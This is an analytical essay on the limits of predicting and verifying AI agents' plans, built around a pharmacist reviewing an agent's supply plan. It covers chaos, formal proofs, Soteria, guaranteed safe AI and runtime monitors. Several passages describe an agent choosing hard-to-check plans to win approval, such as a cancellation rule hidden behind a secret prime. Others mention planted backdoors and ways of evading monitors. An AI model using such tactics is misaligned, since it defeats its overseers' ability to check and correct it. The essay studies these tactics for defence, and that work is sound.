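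A common reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Changing the delivery day might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but keeping it the same might too, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. So the expected difference is zero, although the actual difference may be enormous. Lenman doubted that ignorance about two possibilities justifies treating them as equally probable.

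Hilary Greaves defended the reply for some cases in her 2016 article *Cluelessness*. Where the evidence is symmetrical, as it is for the delivery day, she thinks people may reasonably ignore the unforeseeable effects and choose based on the rest. This seems right, because the unforeseeable effects give no reason to favour either day.

But Greaves argues that many important decisions are not like this. Sometimes there are specific reasons to expect large effects in opposite directions, with no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is giving money to a charity that saves lives. Saving lives also affects the size of the future population, which might be good or bad for later generations. The arguments on each side are different in kind, and they don't cancel out merely because nobody knows which is stronger.

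The pharmacist's decision to drop the old supplier may have effects of both sorts. If the old supplier closes, the remaining suppliers could raise their prices, and hospitals across the region could face shortages for years. Or the remaining suppliers could grow large enough to keep bigger reserves and prevent shortages. Suppose she values the plan's foreseeable benefits at 10 units, and the experts she consults put the expected long-run effect anywhere between −3 and +4. The plan is worthwhile on all of these estimates, so she doesn't need to settle the experts' dispute. If the estimates ran from −30 to +40, her decision could depend on which one she accepted, and running more simulations of the thirty days wouldn't resolve the dispute.

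## Do the same limits bind the AI that makes the plan?

The pharmacist can't work out whether dropping the old supplier will help or harm the region's hospitals over the next ten years. The agent that wrote the plan may have read far more than she has, and it calculates much faster. If the agent can't predict such effects either, it cannot have chosen the plan to bring them about. If it can, she may be approving effects that it intends but she can't foresee.

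### The symmetry argument

Greater intelligence does not free a reasoner from chaos or undecidability. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this to a machine with unlimited intelligence, memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. The paper argues that chaos would eventually defeat such a machine's forecasts because no machine can measure anything perfectly. This is its answer to the mathematician Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that an intellect which knew every force in nature and the position of every object could calculate the whole future.

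They conclude that some tasks have a "low ceiling", meaning that even a superintelligence would do them badly. AI Impacts compares three games. Almost anyone can learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a machine can't do better. Computers play chess far better than any person. But nobody can plan a pinball shot that depends on more than a few bounces, so a superintelligent player would have to rely on faster reactions or keep the ball away from the disks.

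An agent can choose an action for its distant effect only if it can predict that the action makes the effect more likely. If no reasoner can predict this, no agent can plan for it. AI Impacts applies this point to a story told among people who worry about AI. A confined AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous because some link in the chain will depend on something chaotic.

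Undecidability also limits the planner as much as the overseer. The planner is itself a program, so it can't decide for every possible program whether that program is harmful. But it doesn't have to, because it can pick a program that it knows how to analyze.

The symmetry argument applies only to effects the planner intends. An agent can still accidentally cause an effect it can't foresee, and it couldn't warn the pharmacist about that effect.

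### Does extra intelligence help less with long-term plans?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields. But they think its advantage will shrink as plans reach further ahead, because beyond some point the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have a decisive advantage over a competitor whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers.

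Barak and Edelman's evidence includes scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests for men who later entered various professions. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8, compared with 6.4 for members of parliament and 6.2 for mayors. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs that require decisions over longer periods or about more people.

The same figures also suggest the opposite, since heads of larger companies scored higher: 5.8 at companies with 10 to 24 employees, 6.2 at those with 25 to 249, and 6.7 at those with at least 250. If running a larger company means planning for more people and further ahead, intelligence seems to matter more as the job grows. The scores cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a machine far outside it.

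Heninger and Johnson, who argue for low ceilings, have their own doubts about this argument. On the AI Impacts page, they suggest that the Swedish figures could reflect a trade-off between intelligence and other useful qualities, such as charisma. They also point out that in a chaotic system, each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit, but the skill required isn't necessarily lower, because good rules of thumb can be hard to find. They think people with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

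In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think people are already close to the limit of accuracy and most of the remaining error is irreducible. They also think chess gives a misleading impression of what superhuman AI could do, because it rewards fast calculation and most real tasks do not.

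This claim is a prediction rather than a finding. Better election forecasts by machines would refute it, but equally poor ones might only mean that nobody had yet found the right method or data. As the Fragile Families Challenge showed, poor forecasts alone are not enough to tell how much of the error is irreducible.

### Planning around the unpredictable parts

Proponents of the symmetry argument have to explain why people's plans ever succeed. People live among chaotic systems, yet they build hospitals, run airlines and land spacecraft, which they could not do if chaos ruled out effective planning. They succeed because the world also contains a great deal of regularity, and the question is how much of it they have yet to find. Nobody has shown that they have found most of it, and anyone who expects science to keep advancing must think that a good deal remains.

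A planner can also avoid depending on the unpredictable parts. Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, made this objection. One wrote that people respond to the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to cope with whatever comes. Another argued that a system asked for plans would produce ones that do not rely on unpredictable things. The pharmacist's larger stock of sedative is an example, since it protects intensive care whether or not it snows.

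Heninger and Johnson expected that unpredictable brains might make people harder to manipulate. But manipulation can work without predicting each person's response. A fraudster can send the same letter to a million people without knowing how any one of them will respond, and needs only a few to pay.

A planner can sometimes control a chaotic system directly. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, swings chaotically, but shaking its support rapidly enough can hold it upright. Sensitivity to small changes can even help the planner. In the multiply-by-ten example, changing the starting number from 0.58273 to 0.58279 makes the fourth number after it begin 0.9 instead of 0.3. An agent that could measure five digits and make a change this small at every step could control the number indefinitely.

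If the agent stopped, though, its influence would last only four more steps. An agent must keep measuring and acting to steer a chaotic system, unlike the AI in the story, which speaks once and waits. The pharmacist can look for such continuing access in a plan and refuse it.

AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce chaos, because plans are easier to make when less is uncertain. It compares this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests and cities tend to be simpler than those that grow without a plan. This tendency might make an agent's plans easier to check, but it can also cause harm. For example, if the agent locked every ward's drug cupboard to prevent hoarding, a nurse might be unable to get a drug at night.

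### What the planner knows and the overseer does not

An overseer should distinguish effects that nobody can predict from effects that the planner predicts but she does not. The first kind can hurt her only by accident, but the planner can use the second kind deliberately. The table compares the planner and the overseer on each of the five obstacles.

| Obstacle | How the planner may be better placed |
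|---|---|
| Undecidability | It can choose a program whose behavior it knows how to prove |
| Hardness | It may have more computing power, or may have built the problem from its solution |
| Irreducibility | It may have run the calculation already |
| Chaos | Hardly at all, since even much better measurements extend a forecast only slightly |
| Missing knowledge | It may know facts that the overseer doesn't, though she may also know facts that it doesn't |

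A plan's effects can be far harder for a reviewer to predict than for the agent that wrote it. Suppose the agent multiplies two secret 200-digit primes and puts the product, N, into the ordering software. It adds a rule that cancels all standing orders if a delivery note contains a number, other than 1 or N, that divides N exactly. The agent knows that either prime would trigger the rule. The pharmacist can read every line of the code, but to find either prime she would have to factor N, which is probably beyond any existing computer. She can still refuse the plan, because an ordering system has no need for such a rule.

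Missing knowledge is a more ordinary source of the gap. The agent may have read in a trade journal that the new supplier closes its refrigerated warehouse every spring, while the pharmacist does not know this. No theorem prevents her from learning it, and the agent could tell her in one sentence. Whether the agent tells her depends on what she asks and what it is trying to achieve.

### Yampolskiy's argument and the chess reply

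Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that part of the gap can never close. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even knowing its final goals:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
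4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

Step 3 is doubtful because someone with a copy of the program could predict its decisions by running it, which requires a computer but not intelligence. The proof works better for a person without a computer, but overseers have computers. At most, it shows that people can't predict every decision. Yampolskiy acknowledges that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and concludes that AI can be made safer but never 100% safe.

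The proof also concerns the agent's actions, not their effects, and the pharmacist already knows most of the actions because she has all twelve steps in writing. She would have to be as good a planner as the agent to find the best plan as reliably. But she only has to judge one plan, which is often easier than finding one.

Chess shows how people can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, considers a game between the world champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell them apart by their moves, and would guess the same move for either in any position, but he can still expect Kasparov to win. Yampolskiy similarly notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves but knew that it would try to win.

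Chess ratings show how confident such a prediction can be. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives the highest human rating as 2882 and puts the best programs above 3600. Under the standard Elo formula, the weaker player's expected share of the points is 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>), where d is the difference in ratings. For d = 718 this is about 1.6%, so the program should score about 98 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. This assumes human and computer ratings are on the same scale, which is only roughly true.

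This reply depends on knowing the goal. A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. If we know the probability of each bounce, we can work out where the ball will end up. To predict the result of Kasparov's game, the reader argues, we would need to know that he was trying to win, even if we had a probability for each of his choices. If someone had paid him to lose, his skill would make a loss more certain.

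It also covers only the goal. A chess game has three possible results, and people care only about which one occurs. If the pharmacist knows that the agent is trying to cut the cost of stock and is good at it, she can expect costs to fall, but she can't infer that the night shift will get its drugs. Yampolskiy similarly points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable result, and that most have harmful side effects.

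She can still exclude some outcomes without matching the agent's intelligence. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people understand ordinary chemistry well enough to know that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not use it to turn lead into gold. Similarly, the bound on the sedative holds however clever the agent is, provided that use and delivery times stay within the assumed limits. But an agent that understood the hospital better than she did might find a way to break one of those limits.

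### Predicting an agent from its past behavior

The pharmacist may hope to learn how the agent will act from how it has acted before. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer could learn this way under favourable assumptions. They describe the agent as using a causal world model to find the probable result of each decision, then choosing the decision with the best expected result. The agent's "beliefs" are the probabilities in this model, which only has to match the agent's behaviour and may not resemble its internal workings.

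They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer knows these effects too, including those of decisions the agent rarely makes. The agent then moves to a new environment. The observer considers every world model consistent with what she has seen, and can rule out a decision only if some other decision is better in all of them.

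In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure, which has two possible levels, also affects recovery. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one of these levels. Of the original patients, 40% had that level naturally.

| Treatment | Recovered among the 40% who had this level | What the other 60% would do at this level | Possible recovery rate if everyone had it |
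|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half, or 20% of all patients | Unknown | 20% to 80% |
| B | All, or 40% of all patients | Unknown | 40% to 100% |

B could therefore be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that fit all the observations. In one, B cures 80% of the new patients and A cures 20%. In the other, B cures 40% and A cures 80%. An agent with the first model would choose B and an agent with the second would choose A, but until now the two agents would have behaved identically.

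The ranges would be narrower if more of the original patients had had this blood pressure. If 80% had, with the same recovery rates among them, B would cure 80% to 100% of patients and A 40% to 60%, so the observer could be certain that the agent would not choose A. With these recovery rates, she can rule out A whenever more than two thirds of the original patients had this blood pressure. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the ranges.

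The ranges are wide because some hidden factor, such as fitness, might affect both blood pressure and recovery, in which case the 40% might differ from the other patients. If the agent and the observer both knew no such factor existed, they could apply the results for the 40% to everyone, and the agent would choose B.

Bellot and colleagues' most pessimistic result is about what they call an under-specified shift, where the agent learns that something about certain variables has changed but not how, as when it moves to a hospital with different patients. They prove in their third theorem that the observer then cannot rule out any decision, however much past behavior she has seen. But if she and the agent both learn that 90% of the new patients have the blood pressure in question, B can be at most about 55 points worse than A, rather than 100, though this still doesn't rule out either treatment.

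The theorem rules out guaranteed predictions but still allows estimates, because it gives a strange world model the same weight as a sensible one. Suppose the pharmacist has two years of records of the agent's orders from the old supplier, then tells the agent that deliveries will work differently. At least one world model consistent with those orders would lead it to order nothing. If the agent has learned from many other hospitals that supplies run out, she has reason to think this unlikely, but that reason comes from what she knows about its training, not from the order records.

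Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the agent's beliefs may be slightly wrong, the range in the first example widens from −40 to +80 points (the original range) to roughly −55 to +88. They also consider an agent that pursues its own idea of recovery instead of the one doctors measure. If at least 90% of measured recoveries also count as successes for the agent, the range is −64 to +82. If nobody knows how the agent's idea of recovery relates to the measured one, nobody can infer from its past behavior which treatment it will choose, just as nobody can predict from Kasparov's skill who will win without knowing what he wants.

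These limits apply to someone who can only watch the agent, and they matter most where a plan leaves decisions open. In step 9 of the hospital's plan, the agent places standing orders for refrigerated medicines. If the plan lists the quantities, the pharmacist can read them. But if the plan only tells the agent to order whatever the wards need, the pharmacist can't be sure it will order sensibly from the new supplier, even after two years of sensible orders from the old one.

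## Can a plan be proved safe before it runs?

Instead of relying on past orders, the pharmacist could make the agent write its ordering rule as a program, then require a proof that the program never orders more than 500 units of any item. The proof would cover every stock level the program could read.

Because of Rice's theorem, no method can determine for every program whether it is safe. Engineers therefore accept a checker that sometimes fails to approve a safe program, restrict what programmers may write, or do both.

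### Tracking ranges instead of values

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a way to build checkers that never miss an error but sometimes raise false alarms. The checker runs the program on descriptions of values, such as "between 0 and 300", instead of the values themselves. The five lines of code below fill a shelf up to 300 units but skip any order under 20. The analysis assumes that the shelf counter always returns a number from 0 to 300.

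| Line of the program | What the analysis records |
|---|---|
| 1. `stock = count_shelf()` | stock is 0 to 300 |
| 2. `order = 300 - stock` | order is 0 to 300 |
| 3. `if order < 20: order = 0` | order is 0 to 300 |
| 4. `total = stock + order` | total is 0 to 600 |
| 5. `send(order)` | no change |

After line 3, the order is either 0 or between 20 and 300. The smallest single range that covers both cases is 0 to 300, so the analysis wrongly treats an order of 7 as possible.

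If no order may exceed 500, the program passes, because the largest order the analysis has recorded is 300. Each range includes every value the variable could have at that line, so no larger order is possible.

Suppose the shelf holds 400 units and the rule is that the total must fit on it. The analysis allows totals of up to 600, so it raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because the order is small whenever the stock is large, and the total never exceeds 300. The ranges don't record this connection. A finer analysis could also record that stock plus order is at most 300, which would remove the alarm, but it would take longer, and other safe programs would still trigger false alarms.

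For a loop, the analysis repeats the steps until the ranges stop growing. A counter that rises by 1 each time would produce the ranges 0 to 1, 0 to 2, 0 to 3 and so on forever, so the analysis soon jumps to "0 or more". This jump ensures that the analysis finishes, but causes more false alarms.

The method works on large programs if its designers adapt it to those programs. In 2003, an analyser called Astrée proved that 132,000 lines of flight control software for the Airbus A340 were free of run-time errors such as division by zero. It took less than an hour and a half and raised no false alarms.

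The proof about the shelf still depends on the counter. If a fault made the counter return −300, the program would order 600 units. The agent can remove this dependence by adding the cap from the earlier example, which reduces any order above 500 units to 500.

### What verified programs assume

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core part of the system, with about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that this code does what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years.

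The proof assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that the start-up code and several hundred lines of assembly code were correct. For some processors, later work removed the assumption about the compiler.

CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program does. By 2009 its code and proofs came to about 42,000 lines and had taken about three person-years of work. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested a range of C compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 errors. The few they found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover. This is good evidence that proofs keep errors out of the code they cover, and that errors remain elsewhere.

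A plan can fail in ways that its proof does not cover, and these can matter more than the errors the proof rules out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Dickson (2024) describes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the physical process of landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

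### A planner that wants approval

An agent that wants the pharmacist to approve a bad plan has a reason to choose one that is hard to check. She therefore can't rely much on the argument, often made by people who think Rice's theorem matters little in practice, that hard cases are rare because programmers do not normally write programs whose behavior depends on an arbitrary Turing machine. Cryptographic results support this worry. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone can plant a flaw in an AI model that is extremely hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

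The overseer can respond by refusing anything that arrives without an argument she can check. George Necula's proof-carrying code, which he described in 1997, does this for programs from untrusted sources:

1. The overseer publishes a rule, such as "the program never cancels a standing order".
2. The agent submits a program together with a formal proof that the program obeys the rule.
3. The overseer's software reads the program and works out a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the rule.
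4. The software checks that the attached proof establishes this statement. If any line of the proof is wrong, the program doesn't run.

The agent has to find the proof, which may be very hard, but the overseer only has to check that each line follows from earlier ones. Dalrymple and colleagues put a proof checker at a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect even if they can't follow the proof.

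This also works against the earlier trick of hiding a cancellation rule that only a secret prime number triggers. The program can cancel orders, so the statement that it never does is false, and the agent can't supply a correct proof of it, however clever it is. The pharmacist therefore doesn't need to find the prime.

The agent can still look for harm that the rule doesn't mention. For example, a program that orders only one vial a month obeys a rule against cancelling orders, but it could still cause a shortage. The overseer now has to write good rules instead of understanding the agent's code, and that is easier only if she knows what she needs to rule out.

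Her policy also means refusing some good plans. Some safe programs have no proof in the standard axioms of mathematics, but a more common problem is that a proof exists and nobody has found it in time. If proofs always cost as much as the one for seL4, few hospitals could insist on them. AI may reduce the cost. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated method extracted an algorithm from a neural network, turned it into ordinary code and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

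### Proving an agent's plan

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that use software tools. The agent must write its plan in a small language of steps, conditions and tool calls. Each tool has a contract stating what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. A language model drafts these contracts and translates the company's policies into logical rules, and people check the results. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks, which had between 24 and 41 rules each.

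An automatic verifier then examines every path through the plan. For example, one airline rule forbids cancelling a reservation unless the agent has first checked that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. A plan would break this rule if it looked up the reservation, confirmed that it was less than 24 hours old and cancelled it without that check. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool, and the agent uses the error message to revise it.

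Soteria keeps verification manageable by rejecting every plan with a loop. The agent would have to replace the loop in step 5 of the hospital's plan with a fixed number of attempts, each written out in full.

In a test with airline tasks, the verifier approved 65 of 68 plans within eight retries when the agent could assemble them from smaller plans already proved correct. When the agent had to write each plan from scratch, only 38 of 60 passed. An overseer who insisted on a complete proof would have refused about 4% of the plans when the agent had proved plans to build from, and 37% when it didn't. If a plan fails, Soteria instead runs the best partly verified version and relies on a runtime monitor to block forbidden steps.

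With the monitor running, the agents broke no rules in 207 tasks with any of the four language models tested. This result is less impressive because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. With one model on the airline tasks, 74% of runs broke no rule when the plans were unverified, 80% when they were verified, and 100% when the monitor was added. Verification alone fell short partly because the model carrying out a plan does not always follow it, so a proof about a plan is useful only if something makes the agent keep to the plan.

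With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% under the best competing method. On 43 longer tasks involving files and documents, the model completed 13 without Soteria, but only 5 of those without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 8, all within the rules.

Earlier systems could verify less. He et al. describe VeriPlan, a 2025 system that checks schedules written by a language model but handles only a single sequence of steps without branches.

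All these proofs depend on the contracts and rules being right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, considers the whole process fragile because the rules may be wrong, the verifier may use an inaccurate model, and blocking individual actions may not make the whole task safe.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs from software to the effects of AI systems in the world. They call this "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a world model with two other parts:

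- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

For the hospital, the specification might require the chance of intensive care running out of sedative to stay below one in 10,000. The world model would describe deliveries, stock and use. The verifier would have to show that the plan stays within this limit, and the pharmacist would refuse the plan if the verifier could not.

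The proposal ranks versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through learned simulators nobody can inspect, to models that experts have audited or that follow provably from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for people to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels count as strong guarantees, and ordinary testing ranks well below them.

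Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest having the model list a set of things people might do instead, and having the verifier check the plan against all of them. The sedative calculation already works this way. But a wider set makes the plan harder to approve. If deliveries could take ten days and use could reach 60 vials a day, the hospital would need 600 vials, which might cost too much or expire before anyone used them.

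They also answer the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic to model, partly by arguing that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If this chance is at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For the hospital's thirty days, with ε at 0.1% a day, this gives 0.999<sup>30</sup>, or about 97%.

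The formula correctly shows how doubts about the model weaken the guarantee, but it can't reduce them, and somebody still has to justify the figure for ε. By the rule of 3/n, ruling out a daily failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years of records from similar conditions.

Another reply is that an AI would have to execute complicated plans reliably to pose a serious danger, so if such an AI is possible, good enough world models must be possible too. This is another form of the symmetry argument, so it doesn't cover accidents. The AI's overseers may also be unable to read its world model.

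Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and a strong reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough to justify the word "guaranteed".

### Dickson's criticism and the replies

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can yet describe the relevant parts of the physical world in symbols accurately enough. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. His main comparison is with self-driving cars. Companies have spent heavily on them and already use formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

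Dickson's most detailed example is a machine that makes DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof that the risk from any sequence it produces stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people requires simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google researchers needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

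In a reply posted with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that this argument addresses a stronger claim than the one in the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine could compare each requested sequence with a list of known dangerous ones without simulating a body. The reader is right about this narrower goal, but the machine might still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list, and the proposal's own example of DNA screening includes the broader goal of limiting harm to health.

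Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the actual machine, which might have a hidden defect or a backdoor. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that reveals tampering, while Dickson expects that people would have to keep inspecting it. The pharmacist can partly avoid this problem by taking the exact program she checked and installing it on the hospital's own computers. If the supplier ran the program on its computers, she would need other evidence that it was the same one.

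The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The proposal defines its guarantees relative to a world model, and Dickson accepts that verification can remove bugs and improve safety. They disagree mainly about how soon anyone could model the most serious threats well enough. Dickson has the better evidence on this for now, since most successes so far concern software. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

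### The British programme in 2026

Dalrymple was the first leader of a £59 million programme to develop these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

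The programme no longer relies on that plan. Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in 2027.

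The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme adds that a planned second round of projects on systems with both software and physical parts will not go ahead. It says rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people much less if others can use equally powerful AI without one.

These reasons concern timing and politics, so the change does not show that Dickson was right about the physical world. But it means the programme will test the idea less in the settings where he expects it to fail. One project continuing from the first round addresses a problem close to the hospital's. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun developing tools with companies.

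Ammann expects AI systems to take over much of the work of finding proofs. People would then have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because even a correct proof doesn't show that a plan is safe if it proves the wrong statement.

### What the pharmacist could have proved

The pharmacist might want proofs of three statements about the hospital's plan, which differ greatly in what they require.

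| Statement | What the proof has to assume |
|---|---|
| The software never orders more than 500 units | The compiler, the computer and the proof checker work correctly |
| Intensive care never runs out of sedative | The same, and also that use stays within 40 vials a day, no delivery takes more than six days, and the stock records are right |
| The plan harms no patient | A precise definition of harm, and a model of everything through which the plan could cause it |

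An agent could prove the limit on orders today, probably in a few lines. It could also prove the statement about the sedative, but the pharmacist must check the assumptions about use and deliveries herself. Nobody has the model needed to prove the statement about patients. That model would have to include the nurse who can't find a drug at night, the missing allergy label and the nursing home on the old supplier's route.

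In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) claims that harm can't even be fully defined. Young treats harm as an uncertain quantity and argues that any finite specification of it contains strictly less information than the concept itself. The mathematics alone shows only that a specification can't contain more. To conclude that it contains less, Young has to assume that some cases remain unclear even when the specification is known. This assumption is very plausible for harm, but it doesn't follow from information theory.

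Young recommends limiting what a machine can physically do, as a circuit breaker does, instead of trying to define everything it should avoid. The limit of 500 units is a similar rule in software, and the pharmacist can have the program proved to obey it without defining harm. But a program that never orders anything also obeys the limit. And if the wards needed 700 units of an antibiotic during an epidemic, the limit would cause the harm she wanted to prevent, even though the software worked as proved.

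## Can checking a plan as it runs replace prediction?

The pharmacist can't prove in advance that the plan won't harm any patients, but she can let it start, watch what happens, and step in when something goes wrong. A runtime monitor automates part of this. It is a program that watches another program's steps and can stop it before it takes a forbidden one. Firewalls work this way and protect computers running programs that nobody has analyzed.

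### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such monitors can do. His monitor sees the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take. It has no information about later steps, or about what the program would have done with different inputs. An enforceable rule must therefore meet three conditions:

1. Whether a run of the program breaks the rule depends on that run alone, and not on other runs the program might have had.
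2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. If a run breaks the rule, it does so after a finite number of steps.

These are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where the bad thing would happen at a definite step. An example is "never cancel the old supplier's orders before intensive care has received a delivery from the new one". A monitor can enforce this by storing one fact, whether the delivery has arrived, and blocking the software from cancelling before then.

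The rule "every ward eventually gets its drugs" fails the third condition. However long a ward has waited, the drugs might still arrive tomorrow, so the rule is never definitely broken. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver.

Adding a deadline, as in "every ward gets its drugs within six days", gives the rule a definite moment of failure, but a monitor still can't enforce it. The monitor can only stop the ordering software, which neither delivers the drugs nor delays the deadline. Meeting the three conditions is therefore necessary but not always sufficient. This gap is serious for the pharmacist because many of the harms she fears consist of something not happening in time. A monitor that could also act would help more, for example by ordering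 from an emergency supplier once a ward had waited four days, but somebody would still have to predict that four days leaves enough time.

The first condition excludes many rules about secrets. Suppose the supplier must not be able to infer from the hospital's orders how many patients have a rare disease. Whether an order for 12 vials reveals this depends on what the software would have ordered for a different number of patients, which the monitor doesn't see. The hospital could enforce a stricter rule, such as "always order 20 vials", but it would waste some vials. Schneider points out that stricter rules may also stop acceptable runs.

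Enforceable rules are easy to combine. A program under two monitors obeys both rules, because stopping a program early never breaks an enforceable rule. The pharmacist can therefore add rules one at a time, but two changes to the stock of sedative could be dangerous together even if each is safe alone.

### A monitor for HaltHarm

No algorithm can always determine in advance whether HaltHarm, a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then harms people, will reach its harmful instruction. A monitor can prevent the harm without that prediction by letting the calculation run and stopping the program if the next instruction is HarmHumans(). If the calculation never ends, the monitor never acts and nobody is harmed.

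This monitor stops every harmful program before it does harm and never interferes with a harmless one. By contrast, a check made before the run must reject infinitely many harmless programs if it is to approve no harmful ones. The monitor doesn't contradict the containment proof, because it only has to detect a harmful instruction when that instruction is next to run.

The result depends on harm being recognisable at the step that causes it. Most harmful steps aren't labelled the way HarmHumans() is. An order for 200 vials of sedative looks the same whether it only supplies intensive care or also takes the supplier's last stock from another hospital.

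Schneider also assumes that the monitor can stop the program and see every relevant step, and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Whoever writes a rule must also identify every way of performing the forbidden act. A rule against sending messages fails if the program can send them by a route that nobody listed, and Schneider warns that some routes may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

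Even a perfect monitor gives no advance warning. If it has to stop the plan on day 26, when most of the hospital depends on the new system, the pharmacist can't learn that from the monitor on day 1.

### Correcting instead of predicting

Feedback means acting on what has just happened instead of on a forecast. A monitor that stops a program is a simple case. An overseer who can also correct a plan as it runs often needs very little foresight, even in a chaotic system.

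In the pinball example, an error in the ball's path grows about fivefold at each bounce, or more if the ball strikes a disk at an angle. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm, and a device can nudge it back onto the intended path after every bounce. Each nudge leaves an error of up to 0.1 mm, which the next bounce increases to about 0.5 mm before the device nudges the ball again. As long as the ball hits the disks nearly head-on, the error after each bounce stays near 0.5 mm, however many times the ball bounces.

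The error grows when corrections are less frequent. If the device acts only after every second bounce, the error reaches 2.5 mm, and after every third, 12.5 mm. A better camera can partly make up for this, and one accurate to 0.02 mm would hold the error at 0.5 mm with a correction every second bounce. Feedback therefore reduces how far ahead an overseer needs to predict, but she still has to predict what will happen until her next correction takes effect, and that correction has to come before the prediction horizon.

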